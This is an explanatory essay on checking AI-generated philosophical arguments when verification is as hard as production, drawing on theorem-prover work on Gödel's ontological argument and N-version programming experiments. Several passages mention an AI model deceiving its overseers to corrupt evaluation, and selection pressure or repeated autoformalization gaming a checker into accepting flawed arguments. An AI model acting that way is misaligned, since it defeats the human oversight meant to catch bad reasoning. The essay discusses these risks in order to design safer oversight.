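# How to oversee AI philosophy when checking an argument is as hard as producing one

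## What is lost when checking is no easier than producing

Oversight of AI means checking what AI systems produce before people rely on it. A common method is to let a system generate many answers, have a person or a program test them, and keep the ones that pass. This works well in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder in philosophy, because judging whether an argument is right may be no easier for a reader than it was for its author. Philosophy includes questions such as which beings can suffer and what people owe to future generations.

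In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog places current models somewhere below doctoral students and above most undergraduates in philosophical ability. The post also discusses handing important decisions to AI systems because they may come to reason about ethics better than people do. If people do hand over such decisions, a bad argument that survives review could determine what gets done.

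### The verification advantage

Factoring is a good example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to produce. Someone who wants the factors of 8,051 and knows no shortcut will try dividing it by each prime in turn, and will fail 22 times before finding that 83 divides it evenly. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. This check works equally well whether the answer came from a lucky guess, a trick (8,051 is 90² − 7²) or a dishonest informant. The difference in difficulty grows with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any practical time.

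The verification advantage is how much easier or more reliable it is to check an answer than to produce it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) uses the phrase "asymmetry of verification" for tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve, such as sudoku. Wei ranks the idea among the most important in AI now that reinforcement learning works across many kinds of task. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, so it needs a trustworthy way to score them.

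Mathematical proofs have a large verification advantage. A proof may take years to find, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can check every step. Philosophical arguments have this advantage only in part. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. For example, someone might argue that anything that can suffer deserves moral concern, that shrimp can suffer, and that shrimp therefore deserve moral concern. Anyone can see within seconds that this argument is valid. To judge whether it is sound, a reader must also check the two premises, which takes much the same work as establishing them.

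### Costly checking and unreliable checking

Checking an argument can fail to be easier than producing one in two ways, which call for different remedies. First, checking may take as much work as producing, as when a referee must redo a long calculation from the start. An institution with enough money and staff can manage this. Second, checking may stay unreliable however much the institution spends on it, in which case extra reviewers increase the expense but provide little more assurance.

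A small calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose that 30% of the arguments an AI system submits are sound, and that a reviewer passes 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 300 are sound and 240 of these pass; 700 are flawed and 210 of these pass. An approved argument is therefore sound in 240 cases out of 450. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

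P(sound | approved) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.53

The weaker reviewer's approval raises the chance that an argument is sound from 30% to slightly over 50%. A stricter reviewer, who passes 99% of sound arguments and 1% of flawed ones, approves 297 of the 300 sound arguments and 7 of the 700 flawed ones, so an approved argument is 98% likely to be sound. These probabilities also depend on the share of submissions that are sound. If only 5% are, which is plausible when a machine produces thousands of arguments, an argument approved by the weaker reviewer is 12% likely to be sound, and one approved by the stricter reviewer is 84% likely to be.

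More reviewers can make up for a weak one if their mistakes are independent. When five of the weaker reviewers judge an argument separately and all approve it, the argument is again 98% likely to be sound. Only about a third of sound arguments (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) get past all five, but each added reviewer reduces the chance that an argument they all approve is unsound.

Suppose the reviewers share a blind spot, so that none of them can see the fault in one flawed argument in ten, perhaps because they all find the same false premise obvious. A majority vote of a very large panel would approve nearly every sound argument and reject nearly every flawed one whose fault is visible, but it would also approve every argument with a hidden fault. Per 1,000 submissions, the panel would approve about 300 sound arguments and 70 flawed ones, so the chance that an approved argument is sound would level off at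 81% however many reviewers were added. If the reviewers share every error, five approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 53%.

These rates are hard to measure in philosophy because finding out how often a reviewer passes flawed arguments requires a set of arguments whose soundness is already known.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They start from one that the researcher Jan Leike made in 2024, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

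Fuzziness alone does little harm. Most people couldn't state what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, but they recognise one at a glance and agree about it. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when they are also hard to supervise, which Bowkis and colleagues define as human judgement of the output being systematically flawed. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light. Polling more physicists would only have confirmed the belief. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually overturned it. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that repeated testing has corrected most such errors in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but has worked less well in psychology, where testing is harder.

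### Whether philosophy lacks the advantage

Most philosophical questions are fuzzy in this sense. People disagree about whether they are also hard to supervise. Pessimists think they are, mainly because philosophy has no experiments like Michelson and Morley's to test its answers.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is one of them, though a moderate one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he is fairly hopeful about evaluating research that resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, because the method of evaluating it comes down to "humans think about it", which he considers comparatively weak. On Carlsmith's view, ethics may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work. A forecast about 2027 can be checked in 2027, and forecasters can meanwhile practise on questions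 that resolve sooner. Ethics provides no such feedback. Philosophers can observe that opinion has converged on some point, but that doesn't show the consensus is correct.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk who has pressed this problem for many years, gives a more radical version of it in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which describes philosophy as in a sense the opposite of mathematics. In mathematics, a proof settles the debate, perhaps after a round or two of repairs. This resembles the complexity class NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough, because a later reply can always change the verdict, as a reply deep in a chess game tree can change the verdict on the opening move. Wei Dai also compares philosophy to a hypothetical computer that may revise its output at any time. Such a computer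 can solve a problem by eventually settling on the correct answer, but an onlooker may never be able to tell that it has finished revising. If philosophy works like that, philosophers could reach the truth and have no way to confirm that they had.

Wei Dai later made the point with a more everyday example. Image generators were then notorious for drawing hands with four or six fingers. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) explains that this problem was likely to be solved because people spot a bad hand at once, which gives developers quick and easy feedback that they don't get on bad philosophy. Hands did improve a great deal in the following years, which fits the analogy but doesn't show how well AI will do philosophy.

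Reviewers' motives are a further worry. *Philosophy versus science versus politics*, in The Conversation, quotes the Oxford logician Timothy Williamson, who observes that philosophers often badly want a particular answer to be right. When the subject is obscure, that desire may overpower their ability to tell good arguments from bad, so much so that evaluations never converge. Unlike a shared blind spot, such wishful thinking can pull reviewers in opposite directions, so that a panel splits and its majority depends on who was appointed.

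*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on a fuzzy task in a neighbouring field. Experienced researchers judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, across 92 pairs. To raise agreement, the researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the team kept only labels given with strong confidence. Even so, estimated agreement among the humans was 77%, where chance would give 50%. The model Fable 5 matched the human preference 60% of the time. These results are only suggestive for philosophy, because research proposals differ from philosophical arguments and experts can agree and still be wrong.

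A post by Bentham's Bulldog takes the contrary view that people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can write, as when they can tell that Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, is doing very good work but cannot match it. If so, checking philosophy is easier than producing it, and the post proposes having each generation of AI systems grade a somewhat better one. It adds that people seem to know many things they cannot directly verify, such as the fact that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. Its other example is that logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if it is true by logic or open to observation, is false, though serious philosophers once believed it.

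The Parfit example shows at most that judging philosophical skill is easier than producing skilled work. Plenty of philosophers admire Parfit's reasoning and reject his conclusions, so recognising the quality of an argument is not the same as recognising its soundness. The author comes close to granting this. The post's evaluators would grade reasoning rather than agreement, and the author allows that an ideal Kantian, who puts duties first, might be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian, who counts only consequences for welfare. A reviewer who grades skill would pass both, although they cannot both be right where they disagree. The author replies that if philosophical competence were purely formal, it would be hard to explain how people came to know as much philosophy as they do. The author is about 60% confident that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover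 the right answers to important moral questions.

One reader who commented on the post at Forethought found it "not at all obvious" that people are better at recognizing good arguments than at producing them. The same reader said that our confidence about the distant stars comes from a well-tested physical theory. On that view, the example relies on indirect evidence and is not a precedent for gaining knowledge by reflection alone.

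*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out Williamson's thesis that philosophy is a science that differs from the others no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If so, AI systems that could automate the rest of science could automate philosophy too. The post aims to put this view into circulation, but still considers Wei Dai more likely to be right. One commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, it has nothing similar to logicians' formalization of mathematics or theorists' formal model of scientific inference, which is at least a rough one. Even if Williamson is right, the sciences differ widely in how well their practitioners catch mistakes, and philosophy could resemble psychology more than physics in that respect.

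### Six responses and how to compare them

The dispute is unresolved, so people who want to use AI philosophy in the meantime need a plan in case checking an argument is little or no easier than producing one. Some plans try to improve the check. One is formalization, which limits AI to questions that someone can write in a logical language, so that a program can check each inference. Another is to get several independent derivations, meaning attempts at the same question whose errors have no common cause, and give weight to their agreement. A third is to use only refutation checks, which can reject an argument by finding a fault but can't certify it as correct.

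Another response is to protect the existing check by limiting optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection favours arguments that evaluators rate highly. In the reviewer example, that pressure would push submissions towards the faults nobody sees. The remaining responses reduce how much depends on the check. Decision-makers can defer a decision, or make a reversible one instead, until people better understand the question behind it. They can also treat AI output as advice to weigh and perhaps reject, rather than letting it settle the decision.

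We can compare the responses by which questions they cover, what they certify, how they fail, and what drawbacks they have. A method may guarantee less than its users assume. For example, a program that checks formal proofs can certify that a proof is valid, but not that its premises are true. A method that wrongly rejects good arguments wastes work, though somebody may notice, while one that accepts bad arguments leaves people confident and mistaken. The drawbacks include expense, delay, and questions left unanswered. For deferral, the main drawback is delay.

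## Confining AI to what can be formalized: theorem provers and Gödel's argument for God

Formalizing philosophical arguments can make them somewhat easier to check, but it is less clear how much philosophy can be done using only arguments that a program can check. Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God is a good test case because it is serious metaphysics and computer scientists have been running it through theorem provers since 2013.

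The work uses several kinds of program, which apply explicit rules of logic and are not language models. An automated theorem prover searches for a proof of a statement from given axioms. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, checks a proof that a person or another program supplies. A model finder looks for a small imaginary universe in which all the axioms hold. If it finds one, the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not contradict each other.

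### Gödel's argument in plain words

Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, recount how the argument became known. In spring 1970 Gödel asked the logician Dana Scott to preserve some of his papers, including a short sketch of the proof, in case he died. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version at a Princeton seminar, without permission, and word spread. Researchers later found a fuller manuscript, dated 1970, among Gödel's papers.

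An ontological argument tries to establish God's existence from definitions and axioms alone, without observation. Gödel defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property. He said little about what makes a property positive and instead laid down axioms for the notion. Scott's version has five:

- Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is itself positive.
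- Being God-like is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Gödel's argument has two more definitions. An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

The proof begins by showing that God is possible. A property that nothing could have trivially implies every property, including its own negation, because there can never be a counterexample. If such a property were positive, its negation would be positive too, which the axioms forbid. So for each positive property, there could be something that has it. Being God-like is positive, so there could be a God-like being.

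The proof then moves from God's possible existence to God's actual existence. A God-like being has only positive properties, because if it had a property that was not positive, the negation of that property would be positive, and the being would have both. Positive properties are necessarily positive, so anything God-like in any possible world has the same positive properties, which makes being God-like an essence. A God-like being also has necessary existence, because necessary existence is a positive property. So if a God-like being exists in some possible world, one exists in every world that is possible from there. Our world is among those if possibility runs both ways between worlds. The same reasoning applies to every other world, so God exists necessarily.

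Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (2014), encoded this argument for a computer. Existing provers couldn't handle "necessarily" and "possibly" directly, so they treated each sentence as the set of worlds where it is true. "Necessarily p" then becomes "p is true at every world possible from this one", which a general-purpose prover can process. The provers LEO-II and Satallax took about a tenth of a second or less to show that positive properties are possible. They ran out of time trying to prove God's necessary existence from the axioms and definitions alone, but succeeded when people supplied the intermediate results.

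The experiments also narrowed an old dispute over Gödel's reliance on S5, a strong logic of possibility and necessity. They showed that the proof needs only the assumption that if one world is possible relative to another, the second is also possible relative to the first. A model finder showed that the argument fails without any such condition. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call the criticism of S5 "provably pointless", which is fair against anyone who objected to the rest of S5, but critics can still object to the two-way assumption.

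### A missing clause in the 1970 manuscript

Gödel's manuscript requires an essence to imply all of a thing's properties but, unlike Scott's version, doesn't require the thing to have the essence. This seemingly trivial omission makes the axioms inconsistent.

Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property trivially implies every other property. By the manuscript's definition, this makes it an essence of everything. A thing has necessary existence only if all its essences have instances, so it would require something that isn't identical to itself. That is impossible, so nothing could have necessary existence. This contradicts the axioms, which make necessary existence positive and imply that, for any positive property, something could have it.

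A prover can derive anything from inconsistent axioms. Gödel's 1970 axioms are inconsistent, so they prove both that God exists and that God does not. Scott's definition of essence blocks the contradiction by adding that a thing must have the property that is its essence. According to Benzmüller and Scott, he added the clause because it seemed natural, without knowing what it prevented. With the clause in place, the model finder Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent.

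Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that nobody noticed the inconsistency until LEO-II detected it in 2013, although the argument had been popular since the early 1970s. Robert Adams had come close, though he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Benzmüller and Scott point out that, in his introduction to the text in Gödel's collected works, he saw that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything and that this had undesirable results. When Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a minor, fixable bug, Benzmüller replied in the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* (2022) that, as far as he knew, nobody had found it before LEO-II.

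Both descriptions are reasonable, since the repair takes one clause but expert readers had missed the contradiction for about four decades. The discovery also took human effort, because LEO-II's refutation was hard to follow. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found it time-consuming to understand and verify, which involved rebuilding it in Isabelle. In their earlier paper, LEO-II found the contradiction in 7.5 seconds when given only the three axioms and two definitions that produce it, but ran out of time on the full set. A prover's failure to find a contradiction is therefore weak evidence of consistency, and a model finder's success in finding a model is much better evidence.

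Provers have exposed faults in other philosophical systems. In *Digitalizacja filozofii formalnej*, Garbacz used publicly available provers to show that a formal ontology (a theory of what kinds of thing there are) published in 2007 was inconsistent. *A Computationally Assisted Reconstruction of an Ontological Argument in Spinoza's The Ethics* (2019) used automated deduction to show that Spinoza's proposition that God necessarily exists does not follow from the definitions and axioms he gave for it.

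### Why every truth becomes necessary

Scott's repaired version has the awkward consequence, called modal collapse, that whatever is true is necessarily true. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it is raining in Vienna. Being God-like is its essence, so being God-like necessarily implies every property it has. Anything God-like in any possible world therefore exists while it is raining in Vienna. The argument has already shown that a God-like being exists in every possible world, so it is raining in Vienna in all of them. The same reasoning works for any truth, including truths about what people choose.

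The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had noticed the modal collapse before the computer experiments, and the provers quickly confirmed it, as *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) records. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo consider it probably the most fundamental criticism of the argument, and say it can even be read as an argument against free will. Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel presumably wanted this result.

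Someone who dislikes the conclusion could reject an axiom. They could also deny that "existing while it is raining in Vienna" is a genuine property, since the derivation needs the logic to count every such description as one. A third option is to change the argument. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022) presents a version that does without essence and necessary existence and avoids modal collapse. Experiments with a proof assistant helped to find this version, but choosing among these responses still takes philosophical judgement.

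### Anselm's argument and Prover9

Gödel's case shows that a prover can reveal human errors. But when the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta used one on an older ontological argument, it correctly processed a flawed translation of the argument and returned a misleading result.

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury described God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Oppenheimer and Zalta formalized his argument in 1991 with three premises. The first is that of any two distinct things, one is greater than the other. The second is that there is something conceivable than which nothing conceivable is greater. The third is that if this thing did not exist in reality, something greater than it would be conceivable. In their logic "there is" doesn't mean "there exists in reality", so the second premise does not by itself mean that God exists. But nothing conceivable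 can be greater than this thing, so by the third premise it must exist in reality.

*A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reported that the theorem prover Prover9 had derived the conclusion from a single premise about what would follow if God did not exist. This seemed to be a real discovery, because anyone assessing the argument would now need to examine only one premise.

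Paweł Garbacz criticised the result in 2012, and Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, acknowledged mistakes in their encoding, some of which Garbacz had noticed. Prover9's language has no way to write "the greatest conceivable thing", so they had to paraphrase it. They had used the same formula for two different claims, that the thing has some property and that there is such a thing. They had also introduced a name for God through an axiom identifying God with the greatest conceivable thing. Every name in Prover9 stands for something, so the axiom guaranteed that there was such a thing and made the premises meant to establish this unnecessary. With a more careful encoding, Prover9 needs all three premises.

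After studying Prover9's output, Oppenheimer and Zalta wrote a different one-premise argument by hand, which they still regard as valid. But Vestrucci (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and in God's Existence*, explains that the premise is questionable because it refers to "the" greatest conceivable thing without any independent reason to think there is one. Taking that reason from the conclusion would make the argument circular, and Oppenheimer and Zalta said in 2011 that without independent support the argument fails to demonstrate God's existence. In 2021 they answered some of Garbacz's criticisms by restating the premise as a claim about all objects, but with that change the argument again needs the other two premises.

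Prover9 correctly proved the conclusion from the formulas it was given, but those formulas differed slightly from the ones Oppenheimer and Zalta had meant to write.

### What the programs certified

In Gödel's case, the programs verified that the conclusion follows from Scott's axioms and definitions, given the two-way assumption about possibility. Nitpick also showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a universe that satisfies them, with one world and a single object, which is God-like. Consistency means only that the axioms do not contradict each other, so this result gives no reason to think they describe our universe.

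These guarantees are nevertheless very reliable. In the 2025 study, some external provers reported proofs that Isabelle could not reconstruct, and Benzmüller and Scott marked those results as not fully verified. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) moved the whole collection to a second proof assistant, proved every named result again and supplied proofs for five results that the original had left unverified. He also tested automated provers on 294 theorems from the collection. Together they proved 232 of these within a minute each. They proved none of the 45 further statements that the original study had refuted or left open. An institution relying on such a check would reject good arguments more often than it accepted invalid ones.

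Checking the proof doesn't establish that its axioms are true. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo leave the critical discussion of concepts, definitions and axioms to people, and one of Benzmüller and Scott's experiments shows why a program couldn't take it over. They replaced Gödel's assumptions about positive properties with matching assumptions about negative ones and proved that an evil being, one with all the negative properties, necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God. The proof uses "positive" only as a label, and readers supply any link to goodness.

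A program also cannot check whether a formula matches what its author meant. Besides Scott's repair, Benzmüller and Scott found another that removes the contradiction by changing the meaning of "necessarily implies", so that an impossible property no longer implies everything. Both repairs give consistent axioms and a valid proof. The choice between them is partly a historical question about what Gödel meant. Earlier notes by Gödel contain the clause that Scott added, which favours Scott's repair, but nobody knows whether Gödel dropped the clause on purpose.

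Similarly, the proof's success may depend on how one reads a footnote. Scott assumes that being God-like is positive. Gödel's manuscript instead has an axiom that the combination of two positive properties is positive, and a footnote extends this to "any number of summands". After Scott's repair, the provers could not show that God is possible from the two-property axiom, but they could once Benzmüller and Scott took the footnote to cover infinite combinations.

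### Letting language models do the translation

People did the encoding in all of these cases, which takes expertise that few philosophers have. Language models could make encoding much easier. Benzmüller and Scott mention growing attention to autoformalization, the automatic translation of proofs and arguments from natural language into logic. If a model translates the argument and a prover checks the result, the translation becomes the least reliable step.

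Benzmüller's move from Isabelle to Lean included a strong check on translation. A comparison tool broke each statement in both languages into its logical parts and found all 548 pairs identical. When Benzmüller deliberately altered some of the Lean statements to test the tool, it reported the changes. This check was possible because both versions were already formal. An English sentence about essence or greatness has no agreed logical structure for such a tool to compare, so someone has to judge whether the formula matches it. That judgment is ordinary philosophical interpretation, and it brings back the unreliability that formalization was supposed to remove.

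Small error rates add up over a whole argument. Scott's version has five axioms and three definitions. If a model translated each one faithfully 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). An accuracy rate measured on mathematics might also overstate accuracy on philosophy, since mathematical terms usually have agreed definitions.

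Repeatedly translating an argument makes it more likely that an invalid one will pass. Suppose that an argument is invalid, but that each new translation has a 5% chance of distorting it into something provable. A system that keeps translating until the prover accepts a version has a 64% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, even if the prover is always correct about the formulas it receives. Rewarding a model for producing provable translations would apply the same selection during training. One safeguard is to settle on a translation before running the prover.

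The Gödel and Anselm cases suggest three further checks, which can catch bad translations but cannot certify that a translation is good. Reviewers should use a model finder to confirm that the translated premises are consistent, since contradictory premises make every conclusion provable. They should also look at which premises the proof used. Prover9's proof did not use premises that Oppenheimer and Zalta had thought essential, which was a sign of a mistake in the encoding. Lean can list the axioms behind every theorem, so this check takes little effort. Reviewers can also derive other consequences from the formulas and ask whether the argument's author would accept them. Modal collapse is the sort of consequence that makes an author reconsider.

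### Automating the checkable part first

Joe Carlsmith's goal in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He proposes to start with the part of this research that can be checked and try to extend from there to the rest.

The proposal is to automate experimental research first, then use large amounts of it to improve how people evaluate conceptual research, which Carlsmith is less hopeful about judging. Carlsmith suggests several ways to do this. Researchers could have one AI system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and measure whether a judge who starts out ignorant reaches the right answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. For philosophy, they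 could plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them unaided, and test whether AI assistance helps those people find them.

Another approach is to study the AI system instead of its individual answers. If people can evaluate problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. The result gives some evidence about how a model trained on both levels will do on level three. Research on models' internal workings might add evidence about whether a model is trying to give a good answer. Carlsmith warns that a model deliberately deceiving its overseers could corrupt the behavioural evidence, so detecting such models is an important part of this approach.

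The plan is not circular, because a team doesn't need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an expert-level alignment researcher will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he expects the full path to safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to need conceptual work that nobody can test at the time. He grants that even the best methods of assisting reviewers may not go very far. For example, a large team of average crowdworkers seems poorly placed to evaluate new string theory, even with AI systems debating the issues in front of them.

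### The questions left over

The obvious objection is that the most important questions are among those that formal checking leaves out. Planting mistakes is the experiment closest to philosophy, but experimenters can only plant mistakes they recognise. The clause missing from Gödel's manuscript would have made an excellent planted mistake, because everybody agrees about the contradiction once someone points it out. The same test wouldn't work for the axiom that necessary existence is positive, because philosophers disagree about whether it is true. Even if assisted reviewers caught 95% of planted mistakes, they might still miss every false premise that both they and the experimenters thought obviously true.

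Carlsmith's partial answer is that researchers could train and test AI systems on the quality of their philosophical work, since philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the conclusions. The aim at this stage is expert-level work, and a great deal of it might eventually lead to the truth. Carlsmith still finds the amount of disagreement in philosophy a reason for pessimism. Excellent arguments for incompatible conclusions are not enough for someone who must act on the answer.

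Population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different people, shows how far formal methods can go with a question of practical importance. Consider an argument that descends from Parfit's work in the 1980s. It uses four claims, each of which many people find plausible:

- A change is an improvement if it makes everyone who already exists better off and adds more people whose lives are worth living.
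- Of two populations of the same size, one with equal welfare and a higher total is better than one with unequal welfare.
- If one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
- A billion people with excellent lives are not worse off as a population than a much larger number whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose a billion people have welfare 100, where anything above zero is worth living. Raising them all to 101 and adding a billion people at 1 is an improvement by the first claim. The average is now 51, so two billion people at 52 would be better still, by the second claim. Repeating these steps gives four billion people at 28, then eight billion at 16, and after seven rounds 128 billion at 4. By the third claim, this population is better than the original billion at 100. If a life at 4 is barely worth living,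 that contradicts the fourth claim.

Once someone has written the four claims as formulas, a prover can confirm that they conflict and show which of them each step uses. This is useful because it shows that no one can consistently hold all four, and it makes clear what someone must give up to reject the conclusion. But a government deciding how much to spend on future generations needs to know which claim to give up, and the proof is equally compatible with dropping any of them.

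How damaging the objection is therefore depends on what people want from AI philosophy. Carlsmith's first stage might cover most of what is needed to build an AI system that does competent alignment research. But it covers very little of what is needed to decide whether shrimp deserve moral concern, because that argument was already plainly valid and people dispute only its premises.

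## Asking for independent derivations: the experiment with 27 programs

Theorem provers cannot settle disputes about premises. Another response is to have AI systems work out the same question several times from scratch and trust the answer on which the derivations agree. Nobody then has to judge whether any single derivation is sound. The hope is that correct derivations will reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. This depends on the mistakes being independent, an assumption that software engineers tested in the 1980s.

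### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for trusting agreement dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions: a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct; every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half; and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. As such a group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100%. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time in a group of five, 92% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 25.

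The theorem requires a correct answer, and some philosophers deny that ethical questions have one. But it doesn't require moral facts to exist independently of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that facts a society constructs would be enough, as long as it constructs them before the vote.

Independence is harder to secure, because even people who never confer usually share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can mislead them all. For example, if one juror gets the verdict wrong, that is some evidence that a witness lied convincingly, in which case the other jurors are probably wrong too.

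Holding the shared influences fixed may well make the jurors' judgments independent, but the theorem still doesn't apply when those influences are misleading. If every juror heard the same convincing liar, each is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger jury makes the wrong verdict more certain. A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for such cases. Under it, larger groups still do better overall if their members are competent more often than not, but the majority's reliability levels off at roughly the chance that the shared influences point towards the truth.

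Larger groups avoid this limit only if each new member adds new evidence, as when several chemists run separate experiments on a liquid and no hidden factor affects them all. But another derivation of a philosophical conclusion is usually a new reading of considerations that everyone already had.

### A million tests

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system uses whatever output most of the programs give. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two controlling signals around Gothenburg. Working out the correct output for thousands of test cases is expensive, so some engineers also proposed running two versions and treating an output as correct whenever both gave it. This is the same idea as trusting philosophical derivations because they agree.

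Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same requirements. The program had to read simulated radar data, test it against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. One condition was whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could consult any reference books but were told not to discuss the project with each other.

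Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the trusted program's, or the program hit an error while running.

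The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together. Given how often each program failed, independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight did on two inputs. Based on the published failure rates, independent programs would have produced, on average, less than one case of three or more failing together across the million inputs.

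Some of the programmers made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in quite different parts of the code, but the same inputs were hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Experience didn't prevent them either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in others.

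Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may catch idiosyncratic mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If so, screening removes the independent errors and leaves the correlated ones. The same could happen when reviewers screen philosophical derivations, because they would tend to miss the errors they share.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped introduce N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA objected strongly. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He and his colleagues pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before those programs were accepted, only one pair was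 identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is not enough to show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six designs were practically the same. Meanwhile, a group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, had collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

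Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. They claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had studied, and the NASA result supports that claim. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the same pattern in 48 programs written by AI systems, with 429 coincident failures where independence predicted 115.

Voting is still useful. In the original experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million tests, and a majority of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed only about once, given their individual failure rates.

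### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Imagine everyone who might write a program for some task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it. Now pick two of these people at random and have them work without any contact. On a particular input, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. Over all the inputs, the chance is the average of θ(x)², and a standard identity splits this into two parts:

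average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

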